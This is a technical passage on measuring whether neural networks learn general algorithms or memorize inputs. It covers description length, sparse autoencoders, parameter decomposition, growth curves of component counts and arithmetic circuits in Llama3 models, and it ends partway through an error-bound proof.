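People worked out most of the explanations above by studying one small network at a time. A computer can also search for explanations, optimizing partly for short descriptions. These searches work on larger networks, but they usually minimize the description length of one input at a time, while the generality test needs the length of the whole explanation.

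### Sparse autoencoders as codes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as the activations. For each input, an encoder selects a few active entries and assigns each a value. A decoder then multiplies each active entry by its value and adds the results.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat this as a two-part code. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the active entries and their values for each input. If the dictionary has D entries, L₀ of them are active, and each value takes B bits, then one input takes at most about

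L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits

because picking one entry out of D takes log₂ D bits. Their example is GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose activations are lists of 768 numbers. They use 7 bits per value and count the bits for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

| Description | Entries | Active entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations sent directly | none | all 768 numbers | 5,376 |
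| Published sparse autoencoder | 25,000 | 65 | 1,405 |
| An entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 50,257¹²⁸ | 1 | about 2,006 |

A small dictionary needs many active entries, and each entry in a huge one takes many bits to identify, so the best size is in between. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the formula instead of adding them. The autoencoder's description is the shortest either way.) The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder because its description captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two are exact.

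The same trade-off appeared in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The researchers trained autoencoders of different widths to meet a fixed tolerance for reconstruction error, then compared the description lengths. The entries in the narrowest dictionaries were small fragments of digits, while those in the widest looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The shortest description used pen strokes that several digits share.

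### Cost per input and total cost

The formula leaves out the decoder because its length is fixed, while the rest grows with the data. This is reasonable for GPT-2. At 7 bits per number, the decoder's 25,000 dictionary entries take about 134 million bits. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token, so it offsets the dictionary's length after about 34,000 tokens.

But this reasoning assumes that the dictionary stays the same size. A dictionary needs entries only for texts that occur in the data, not for every possible text. With a billion tokens and one entry for each, picking an entry takes 30 bits and its value takes 7, so each token takes 37 bits instead of 1,405. The formula therefore ranks this dictionary far ahead of the published autoencoder. But the dictionary is a lookup table of activations, and each of its billion entries takes 5,376 bits to write down. With those bits included,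 the total is slightly longer than sending the activations directly.

Addition shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a network adds two numbers below N, and we explain it with a dictionary whose entries are either on or off and take 1,000 bits each to define. If the dictionary has an entry for each number, describing a pair means picking two entries, which takes 2 log₂ N bits. If it has an entry for each pair instead, we pick only one, but that takes log₂ N² bits, which is the same amount.

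| N | Bits per pair, either dictionary | Total, one entry per number | Total, one entry per pair | Plain table of sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 425 |
| 100 | 13.3 | 100,000 | 10 million | about 76,000 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 1 million | 1 billion | about 11 million |

The totals include only the dictionaries, since anyone who knows the pair can work out which entries are active. The description length per pair is the same for both dictionaries at every N, but by N = 1,000 one dictionary is a thousand times as long as the other. Counting active entries would favor the longer dictionary, which uses one entry per pair instead of two.

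Minimizing the number of bits per input can even rule out the most general description. A dictionary with an entry for each digit in each column needs only 30 entries at N = 1,000, or 30,000 bits in total. But each pair uses six entries, and specifying them takes about 29 bits instead of 20.

Some methods do include the dictionary. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalizes each entry according to its largest value anywhere in the data. An entry adds to this penalty as soon as one input uses it, and further uses add nothing unless the value is larger. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the dictionary's length among the tokens it serves. If the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of tokens, its length per token doesn't shrink, so the measure still reflects the growth. The paper uses this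 measure to compare dictionaries for a vision model, and finds that entries made of several directions describe the model's activations more compactly than single directions do.

### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries tend to replace one broad entry with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary may have one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger one has separate entries for base64 digits and letters.

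Ayonrinde and colleagues show that counting bits instead of active entries prevents some of this. Suppose two properties each hold for 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one entry for each property, or three entries for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-entry version always has fewer active entries on average. If the properties are independent, splitting reduces the average from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the code from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input. If both properties hold together for 9% of inputs, splitting shortens the code from 0.938 to 0.598 bits per input.

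However, ordinary sparse autoencoders don't minimize bits. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that under their usual objective, the entries of a wide enough dictionary keep splitting until every direction that occurs in the data has its own entry. In the best dictionary under that objective, no entry can be active only when another is, so "base64" and "digits in base64" cannot both be entries, even if the network represents both. A growing dictionary may therefore result from the search method, so a tester cannot take it as evidence that the network stores its inputs separately.

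Dorrell also found that trained autoencoders met the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their own training data, but increasingly failed them on data further from it. A tester who widens the range of inputs should therefore train a new dictionary for each range.

### Dividing up the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes activations, which are the results of a computation. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the weights that carry it out. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list θ and looks for components that add up to it:

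θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

As few components as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be simple. Braun and colleagues measure simplicity by rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix reads from. A rank-one matrix reads the activations along a single direction and writes its result along another, so two short lists of numbers define it. The description length for an input x is

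L(x) = Σ (log₂ C + α · rank(P_c)), summed over the components that x needs

where α is the number of bits per unit of rank. With 1,024 components, picking one takes 10 bits. If two rank-one components always work together, merging them saves 10 bits each time. If they often work separately, merging them adds α bits whenever an input needs only one. If α is 0, everything merges, and the decomposition just returns the whole network as a single component.

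The search estimates how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the most important ones, and adjusts the components until the output matches the original network's. This method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons. But it took a lot of compute and often needed extensive tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical by using rank-one components that each belong to a single weight matrix.

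### Why the other components must be removable

A set of components can add up to the network's weights, with few of them necessary on each input, and still be a lookup table. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. For every input, one could invent a component that produces the network's output on that input by itself, then add one more component equal to the difference between their sum and the real weights. The components would then sum exactly to the weights and each input would need only one of them, but the result would be what the paper calls "a giant lookup table" of the training data, which could be built without looking inside the network.

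To exclude such cases, they require that the components an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination, completely or partly, without changing the output. The invented components fail this test because the output stays correct when all the unneeded ones are removed, but changes when some are left partly on. A real mechanism that the input doesn't use can be on or off without affecting the output.

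In adversarial parameter decomposition, a second network estimates the importance of each component at each token, from 0 to 1. A component with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be scaled to anything between 0 and 1. Nobody can try every combination of scalings, so the method picks some at random and searches for others that change the output most. Training then adjusts the components so that the output changes as little as possible.

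### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed all the weights except the embeddings, about 28 million in 24 matrices. The search allowed up to 38,912 rank-one components but used only 9,972. Processing a token takes an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%.

The loss in predicting the next token measures how well the components reproduce the model. For scale, the last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

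| Components in use | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded components scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The components together perform almost as well as the original network, but keeping only those that each token supposedly needs makes performance noticeably worse. The worst cases are much worse still, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. So the requirement that excludes lookup tables holds only against a weak search. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a perfect adversary could add up tiny amounts of noise from many unused components,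 but they admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

There is better evidence that the method avoids feature splitting. When the search was given half, twice and four times the original number of components, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained for comparison, which use a dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input, the number of dictionary entries in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. When small and large versions of each method were compared, 57% of the small transcoder's entries had more than one match in the large one, against 2.7% of the components.

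This result removes one source of misleading growth in the number of components, so parameter decomposition is a better starting point for counting components across input ranges. However, the data stayed the same throughout, so the result does not show how the number of components grows with the covered inputs.

The total length is less impressive than the sparsity. Listing the 205 components used for one token takes about 2,700 bits. Defining a component takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the dictionary of all 9,972 components takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights. The dictionary may therefore be no shorter than the network. Bushnaq and colleagues leave it out of the length when they group components that work together, because it is counted only once and becomes negligible in a large dataset. That is true if the dictionary is fixed,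 but the generality test must check whether it stays fixed.

Braun and colleagues expect the number of components to stay below the number of weights. If growth flattened near that limit, we would learn only that the network is finite.

### Searching over a stated set of inputs

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, adapted the method to look only for the components needed to process a chosen set of inputs. They put everything else into one leftover component per matrix. The search also uses ordinary text, with the leftover component switched on, so that the components it finds interfere as little as possible with other inputs.

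On the same four-layer model, they found 1,638 components for CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. A model made only of these components stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tried.

They also compared a search over two prompts together with searches over each prompt alone. The prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" together needed 77 components. Of these, 32 matched components from both single-prompt searches, 18 matched only those for numpy and 19 only those for pandas. Sharing components in this way keeps a dictionary from growing as fast as the number of inputs, but two memorized phrases are too few to plot that growth.

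In a larger model, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of two pairs of components. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. The search had not optimized for this result, so the result is good evidence that the components describe how the model makes these completions. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn, however, that the search can miss a mechanism if another one does the same job.

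### A short list of weights is only a proxy

Even a faithful and complete list of components does not explain how they work together to produce the output. MLP neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one component can depend on which others are active. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call the length of the parameter description "merely a proxy measure" for the length of a description of the computation. Compositional description length, by contrast, also counts the connections between parts.

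A low rank doesn't guarantee simplicity. In one hand-built network with 64 small mechanisms, only one mechanism is active at a time. The weights of eight mechanisms can add up to a single rank-one matrix, so eight components can cover all 64. Each input needs one component whether the mechanisms are merged or separate, so minimizing the number of active components doesn't favor separating them.

Their partial answer is a frequency penalty. If a component is fully important on f tokens and unimportant on the rest, the penalty is proportional to

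f log₂(1 + f)

For a component that matters on 1,000 tokens, this is about 9,970. If it splits into two that matter on 500 tokens each, the total falls to about 8,970, while the number of active components per token stays the same. The reasoning is that an error in a frequently used component affects more outputs, so the component has to be specified more precisely. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this measure one of many possible proxies, and say that a general measure of a component's simplicity is still an open problem.

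The penalty also can't replace the total description length, because it keeps falling as components get narrower, reaching 1,000 when a thousand components are used once each. Only the requirement that unneeded components be removable stops the search from making them that narrow, so the weak results against a strong adversary are more worrying.

General algorithms pose a further difficulty, because every input they cover uses them. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader asked whether the method works only for mechanisms that few tokens use. The reply was that it can find very common ones, such as a pair of components, important on nearly every token, that direct attention to the previous token. But it would struggle to separate several mechanisms in one layer if every token used all of them. A tester who decomposes an adding network using only sums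 would face this problem, since the steps for the digits and the carries might be active on almost every input. Including other tasks in the data would help separate addition from the rest of the network, but separating the steps of addition from one another requires sums that use only some of them, such as sums without carries.

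## Counting the components needed as the input range grows

A list of 3,200 components is short compared with a table of a million sums but long compared with the rule for column addition, so a count at a single input range is hard to interpret. A tester can learn more by measuring how fast the count rises as the range widens.

### The procedure

1. Choose nested ranges, such as operands below 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, so that each range contains all the inputs of the one before.
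2. Decide what counts as a component, and what value replaces the activation of a component that the tester removes.
3. Fix the faithfulness threshold. For example, the remaining components must keep the score of the network's answer within a stated distance of its original value.
4. For each range, find the smallest set of components that meets the threshold.
5. Plot the size of that set against the number of inputs, together with the network's accuracy.

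The fourth step is the hardest, because even a network with 31 neurons has about two billion possible sets of neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a greedy search, which starts from the whole network, tries removing each component in turn, and keeps every removal that leaves the network within the threshold.

The tester also has to decide what "smallest" means. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines the outputs of six components with XOR. One component copies x₂, two copy x₁, two compute x₁ XOR x₂, and one always gives 0. Each duplicated pair cancels, so the network outputs x₂. Each set of components below also outputs x₂, and each is minimal in some sense.

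| Meaning of "minimal" | Components kept | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Removing some component breaks the set | All except the constant 0 | 5 |
| Removing any one component breaks it | x₂, x₁, x₁ | 3 |
| Removing any combination breaks it | x₁, x₁ XOR x₂ | 2 |
| No smaller set works | x₂ | 1 |

On this network, the greedy search removes the constant and then stops at the five-component set, because removing any one of those five changes the output. The five-component set therefore meets both the first and second definitions, although much smaller sets would also be sufficient. If adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, the search always reaches a set from which no combination of components can be removed. Under the same condition, a tester can also find a lower bound on the minimum by looking for groups of components whose removal always breaks the network. Every sufficient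 set must include at least one member of each group, so if ten groups share no members, the minimum is at least ten.

### Two limits on every curve

Suppose the threshold is a worst-case tolerance, so the reduced network must stay within a distance δ of the original on every covered input. A set that meets this threshold on a wide range also meets it on any narrower range inside it, because the wide range includes all the same inputs. If m(R) is the size of the smallest sufficient set for a range R, then

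m(R₁) ≤ m(R₂) whenever R₂ contains R₁

The minimum therefore cannot fall as the range widens. If a measured count falls, the search missed a smaller set on the narrower range, and the tester can correct the count by reusing the set from the wider range. This reasoning holds only if the replacement values are the same on both ranges. If removed neurons take their average activation over the current range, those averages change with the range, and the minimum can fall.

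The size of the network sets the other limit. The whole network always meets the threshold, so the count can't exceed its total number of components. The shortest explanation also can't be longer than a list of the weights with instructions for running them. Every curve for a fixed network therefore levels off, even if the network has stored its answers one by one. Claims about unlimited growth can only concern a family of networks, with a different network trained for each N.

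### Reading the curve

The counts below are invented to show how the main shapes differ for addition. They all start at 40 components.

| Shape | N = 100 | N = 200 | N = 1,000 | N = 2,000 | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | The same parts handle every size |
| Logarithmic | 40 | 46 | 60 | 66 | Finer detail for larger numbers |
| Stepped | 40 | 60 | 60 | 80 | A new group of parts for each extra digit |
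| Proportional | 40 | 160 | 4,000 | 16,000 | Separate parts for separate inputs |
| Levelling | 40 | 160 | 900 | 1,000 | The network has no more parts to add |

A curve with one step per digit looks logarithmic if the tester measures only at N = 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so the tester also needs to measure at ranges in between. A step at each new digit is compatible with column addition in a network that has a separate copy of the procedure for each column, as we saw with languages that have no loops. A step anywhere else is more suspicious, because it may mark the edge of a special case.

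For intermediate curves, a tester can calculate an exponent from two ranges:

b = log(m₂ / m₁) / log(M₂ / M₁)

Here m is the number of components and M is the number of inputs. The exponent b is 0 if m stays constant as M grows, and 1 if m grows in proportion to M. In our earlier example of neurons that each respond to a band of 30 results, the number of bands rose from 7 to 67 while the number of input pairs rose a hundredfold, so b is about 0.49.

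A curve that levels off is the most ambiguous shape. The network might have a complete general procedure by N = 1,000, or it might have run out of narrow rules. In the second case we would expect its answers to get worse as the range widens further, so the plot should include accuracy. If the curve levels off near the total number of components, it does so only because the network has few components left to add.

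### Widening the range in practice

Hadad and colleagues widened the input range at a fixed worst-case tolerance, although they used image classifiers rather than arithmetic. One of their networks has 31 neurons and recognizes handwritten digits. For each test, they took three images of the same digit and covered every image that differs from one of the three by at most ε at each pixel. They set removed neurons to zero and allowed the correct digit's score to change by at most 2.

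The table gives averages over about 100 tests for two versions of the greedy search. One checked only the three original images. The other used a verification program to prove that the tolerance held over the whole range.

| ε | Neurons, proved | Neurons, three images checked | Share of the checked sets that hold over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 14.5 | 12.6 | 46% |
| 0.009 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 25% |
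| 0.010 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 19% |
| 0.050 | 28.8 | 12.6 | 0% |

The count from three images stays at 12 or 13 neurons because the search used the same three images every time. At the widest range, none of those sets work, so this count doesn't show how many neurons are needed there. The proved count nearly doubles as the range grows and ends close to the network's total of 31, so we can't tell how it would have continued in a larger network.

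These ranges contain slightly altered pictures, with no rule like addition to discover, so the results are evidence about the method more than about generality. The method is also slow. At the widest range, the search with proofs took an average of 28 minutes for 31 neurons. Testers of a language model currently have to rely on samples, and should draw new ones from each part they add to the range.

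### Arithmetic in Llama3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues give one of the most detailed counts for a language model. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, released between 2021 and 2024, so their results may not apply to later models.

Researchers looked for the important components in Llama3-8B by running a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replacing one component's activation with its activation on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A component matters if this makes the original answer less likely and the other answer more likely. Only six attention heads mattered for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication. Three of these heads copy the two operands and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the MLPs compute the answer. Probes could read the answer at that position only from about the middle of the network onward.

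Nikankin and colleagues then ranked the individual neurons in the last 16 layers for each operator. They measured the faithfulness of a set C of components as

F(C) = [S(C) − S(∅)] / [S(M) − S(∅)]

where S is the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer. M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component held at its average activation. Keeping 200 neurons in each of the 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness and correct answers. That makes 3,200 neurons per operator.

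Next they checked whether these neurons follow simple patterns. A neuron might respond to operands or results in a certain range, to numbers that leave a certain remainder, to a digit in a certain place, or to two equal operands. For division, some neurons respond to a small set of unrelated results. For a pattern that covers k prompts, they took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active or, for patterns in the result, added most to the right answer's score. The neuron matched if at least 60% of those prompts fit the pattern. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, 91% matched at least one pattern.

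Switching off all the neurons that match a pattern reduced accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts usually fell less. This is good evidence that the patterns help produce the answers. The model still got many prompts right because several patterns support each answer.

Having more matching rules did not make an answer more reliable. When the model answered wrongly, more neurons matched the prompt on average than when it answered correctly, but they raised the right answer's score slightly less. Counting rules therefore can't replace checking the answers.

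The study used only one input range, with both operands running from 0 to 300. This gives 90,601 additions, but only one point on the curve of component count against input range.

### A rough estimate in bits

Nikankin and colleagues do not measure their explanation in bits, but its length can be roughly estimated. If each of the 3,200 neurons follows one rule, and each rule takes 50 bits to state, the rules would take 160,000 bits in total. About 18 of the 50 bits would identify the neuron among 16 layers of roughly 14,000 neurons each, and the other 32 would describe its pattern and strength.

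| Additions covered | Number | Plain table (bits) | Fair table (bits) | Rules (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operands up to 300 | 90,601 | about 836,000 | about 407,000 | 160,000 |
| Operands and sum up to 1,000 | 501,501 | about 5 million | about 2.4 million | 160,000, if the same rules suffice |

On these assumptions, the rules are about 31 times shorter than the plain table for the wider range and 15 times shorter than the fair table. But nobody has shown that the same 3,200 neurons are enough for inputs up to 1,000.

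The estimate also leaves out the residual, the corrections needed where the rules and the model give different answers. If they differed on 5% of the 501,501 additions, the corrections would take about 394,000 bits, more than twice as many as the rules. We can't calculate the real figure from a faithfulness score, which measures how strongly the model favors the right answer, not how often the explanation and the model agree.

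The 9% of neurons with no recognized pattern are a bigger problem. Each neuron in Llama3-8B has three lists of 4,096 weights, which take about 197,000 bits at 16 bits per weight. Listing the weights of the 288 unmatched neurons would take about 57 million bits, more than ten times the length of the plain table for the wider range. The explanation also has to cover the attention heads and the earlier layers, which the faithfulness test left largely in place. The 160,000 bits are therefore best seen as the length the rules might have if every neuron were as simple as its label.

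### Later studies of arithmetic heuristics

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines additions with operands from 0 to 99 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It finds neurons that respond to the sum's last digit, its tens digit or its remainder after division by a small number. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kinds of features. The two studies can't be treated as two points on a growth curve because they used different models and different methods of finding neurons.

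The component count can depend heavily on the method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) looks in Llama 3 8B for neurons involved in a particular digit of the answer to an addition. At the best thresholds, an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer belonged to one of these digit-specific groups, about 40 times the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues kept. The two studies address different questions, so both figures can be right, but a curve combining them would not show how the count grows with the input range.

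Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, widened the range of inputs by varying their format. They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and looked for important neurons that all three formats share. For addition and subtraction in Llama-3-8B, roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer were enough to keep nearly all of the model's preference for the right answer. For multiplication and division, the share kept rose more slowly as they added neurons.

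The model got some prompts right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. The model therefore does not seem to need a separate set of late-layer neurons for each format, so the component count would barely grow as formats are added.

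A description can still get longer when the number of components stays the same. Averaged over the four operators, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same families of patterns in all three formats. An explanation might therefore need a somewhat different rule for the same neuron in each format. Naganna and colleagues kept the answers below 1,000 and did not compare number ranges.

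*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* describes heuristics whose number need not grow with the input range. The models picked the larger of two quantities, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. Their preferences depended mainly on which numeral and which unit was larger, rather than on the two lengths after conversion to the same unit. For close comparisons of metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, these two cues explained 76% of the variation in the model's preference, while the true difference explained 2%.

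The paper does not count components, but each cue applies to numbers of any size. An explanation based on these cues could stay short over a very wide input range, even though the model often gets close comparisons wrong.

### Growth across a family of networks

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks to add modulo n for many values of n and counted the frequencies each network used. The modulo-59 network in our earlier example used four frequencies. In networks that learned their own representation of each number, the count rose with the logarithm of n.

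They also prove that this many frequencies can be enough. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than δm if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

When ρ and δ are both 0.5, this requires 10 frequencies for n = 59 and 21 for n = 5,900. This increase in n multiplies the number of input pairs by 10,000 but only roughly doubles the number of frequencies.

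But the count grows much faster with n in networks that have one hidden layer and receive each number as a separate input switch instead of a learned representation. These networks use about n/2 frequencies, or 29 for n = 59 and 2,950 for n = 5,900. McCracken and colleagues interpret both kinds of network as implementing the same abstract algorithm, and they don't know why adding a layer or a learned representation changes the count so much. A steep increase may therefore reflect the network's design rather than memorization.

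The growth rate also depends on which component is counted. McCracken and colleagues could not determine how many neurons each frequency needs as n grows. If that number also rises, the neuron count will grow faster than the frequency count in the same networks. Every network with learned representations has a separate list of weights for each input number, so its total size grows at least in proportion to n. A formula based on a few frequencies could still describe those lists briefly if they fit it closely.

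### A multiplication rule that stays the same size

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a neural cellular automaton, a grid in which one small network updates every cell from its own value and those of its eight neighbors. The network has only 321 parameters, in contrast to the 3,200 neurons in Llama3-8B. It learned from binary numbers of two to six bits and then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error in any of the tests. The products of the largest numbers have about 2,467 decimal digits.

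The method is a form of long multiplication:

1. Multiply every bit of one number by every bit of the other, and arrange the results in a grid.
2. Move the values diagonally, one cell at a time, toward the first column, so that those with the same place value end up in the same row.
3. In the first column, keep the remainder after division by 2 and carry the rest to the next row.
4. Repeat the diagonal moves and carries until nothing changes. The first column is then the product in binary.

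The number of repetitions grows with the length of the numbers, from at most 6 in training to 4,106 at 4,096 bits, but the parameters stay the same. Stored at 32 bits each, the parameters take 10,272 bits. A table of all products of two n-bit numbers takes 2n × 2^(2n) bits, which is 10,240 for five-bit numbers, 49,152 for six-bit numbers and about 137 billion for 16-bit numbers. The grid layout and the instruction to repeat also need describing, but the length of that description does not depend on n, except for the few bits needed to specify n.

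The rule should keep working on longer numbers because the steps above never produce a cell value greater than 3, however long the numbers are. The small network therefore receives only a limited set of neighborhoods, and short numbers can include nearly all the cases that long ones produce. The tests support this, although Wei tried only 50 random pairs at each length above 16 bits. Fifty correct answers out of 50 give 95% confidence that accuracy exceeds 94%.

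A tester who counted every cell update as a separate component would miss this, because the number of updates grows from at most 432 for six-bit multiplication to about 138 billion for 4,096-bit multiplication. As with parity, the curve is flat only if the description language has loops.

However, Wei supplied much of the algorithm. The grid contained the products of the individual bits, and the training examples showed the correct next step from many intermediate states. The experiment shows what the growth curve of a learned general rule can look like, but not that ordinary training on questions and answers would find such a rule. A transformer with 6,625 parameters also learned the single step perfectly from the same grid, but its accuracy fell to zero when it had to repeat the step on numbers longer than those in training.

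Even 321 parameters may be more than the rule needs. Training produced an automaton that worked on longer numbers in 3 of 10 runs with 81 parameters, 9 of 10 with 161, and all 10 with 321. A count based on a trained network can therefore include parts that made the rule easier to learn but are not needed to state it.

### Errors that distort the count

Changing the threshold between input ranges can create or hide growth in the number of components. In the 31-neuron network, Hadad and colleagues kept ε at 0.01 and varied the allowed change in the correct digit's score. The average proved count was 22.0 neurons at a tolerance of 0.5, 15.8 at 2 and 12.3 at 3. If a tester accepted a looser match on a wider range because the search had become difficult, the growth curve could look flat or even fall. The threshold can also drift unintentionally when researchers require only "high" faithfulness.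 Nikankin and colleagues accepted 0.97 for addition with six attention heads and 0.90 for multiplication with 20, which is reasonable in a study of one range but unsuitable for a growth curve.

If the tester averages error over inputs, the minimum number of components can fall as the range grows. Suppose a set of components gives the wrong answer on 10 of the 100 pairs below 10, and on no other pair. Its error rate is 10% at N = 10 but only 0.1% at N = 100. With an allowed error of 1%, the tester has to add components for the narrow range but not for the wide one. A worst-case threshold avoids this. If that is too strict for a large model, the tester can apply the same limit on average error separately to the original range and each newly added part.

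Many studies of circuits, including those by Nikankin and by Naganna, identify components using only prompts that the model answers correctly. This makes sense for studying how correct answers arise. But if the model starts to fail on larger numbers, the filter keeps only the prompts that the model's existing rules still handle, so the component count grows more slowly than it should. A tester should report how many prompts the filter removed at each range and include the failures in the residual.

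The count can also mislead because one component can have several functions. Nikankin and colleagues show a neuron in Llama3-8B that matches three patterns for addition: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with 5 as the tens digit. If a wider range gave such a neuron a fourth pattern, the explanation would need another rule but the neuron count would not change. Neurons can also be used for several operators. On average, the neurons shared by two operators make up 54% of all the neurons that either uses, so about 2,200 of each operator's 3,200 neurons are also used for the other. Adding the neuron counts for the four operators would therefore include many neurons more than once. It is better to count each neuron once and then measure the length of all its rules.

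The way a model splits numbers into tokens can make the component count jump at a particular input range. The Llama3 models read a whole number below 1,000 as one token, while for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J the limit is about 520. Beyond the limit, the model has to combine several tokens to read an operand and produce the answer over several steps. The tester then has to look for components at more positions in the text, so the count may rise sharply even though the arithmetic has not changed. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which read one digit at a time might add differently, since column addition depends on having separate digits. Such a model would suit this test better because its format stays the same from one digit to the next. For other models, the tester should measure several ranges on each side of the limit rather than draw a single curve through it.

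## Why a short explanation may not describe a general algorithm

A network may fail on the first input outside the covered range even if its explanation matches it on every input within that range, takes far fewer bits than the lookup table, and stays the same length as the range grows. Description length can also make a general algorithm look like memorization, because some general procedures take many bits to describe.

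### Addition and quus

A description of the covered inputs implies nothing about other inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents Kripke's example of someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 and works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A skeptic objects that this person has always used "plus" to mean quus, which matches addition except that it gives 5 if either number is 57 or more. Every earlier sum the person has done fits both operations. Doing larger sums doesn't settle which one the person meant, since Kripke can redefine quus to differ from addition only at numbers too large for the person to add.

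Kripke rejects the reply that addition is simpler. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the skeptic denies that there is any fact about which operation the person meant. A trained network is an easier case, because its weights determine its output for 68 + 57 and anyone can run it to find out. But as with plinus, a tester always has larger numbers left to try.

Description length barely distinguishes addition from quus. At N = 1,000, describing column addition with its digit sums takes 2,838 bits, while the plain table takes about 11 million. Adding the sentence "If either number is 1000 or more, answer 5." turns the description into a procedure for quus and makes it 344 bits longer, but it is still about 3,400 times shorter than the table. For other values of N, only the limit in that sentence changes, and stating it in binary takes about log₂ N bits, or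 10 for a limit of 1,000 and 20 for a limit of a million.

The explanation "It adds numbers below 1,000" is equally true of a network that adds and one that computes quus, a function that matches addition below 1,000 but differs from it for larger numbers. The explanation takes the same number of bits for both networks because it covers only numbers below 1,000, so it doesn't need an extra sentence about what quus does above that limit.

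The researchers He and Wu found a quus, a function that matches addition only on some inputs, in networks they had trained. They built a memory and trained a small network, the controller, to operate it. After training on binary sums of up to ten symbols, the machines added correctly on the sums used in training but made errors on longer ones, more often in the higher digits. After training on sums of up to twenty symbols, the errors almost disappeared, and the machines got at least 99.2% of sums of two 100-digit binary numbers exactly right.

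According to He and Wu's count, inputs of up to nine symbols cover every situation an addition procedure must handle. The shorter training set therefore covered the whole procedure, but the controller had enough spare capacity to fit the same sums with a different rule. For example, such a controller could count the symbols and change its answers once the count passes ten.

### What the error bound guarantees

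Short rules do come with a guarantee on some new inputs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the standard version. Fix a description language in advance, with no description forming the beginning of another, and draw n inputs independently at random. With probability at least 1 − d, every rule of L bits that fits all n inputs has an error rate of at most

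(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n

The proof takes three steps:

1. A rule with error rate p fits all n inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np).
2. If p is above the bound, this probability is less than d × 2^(−L).
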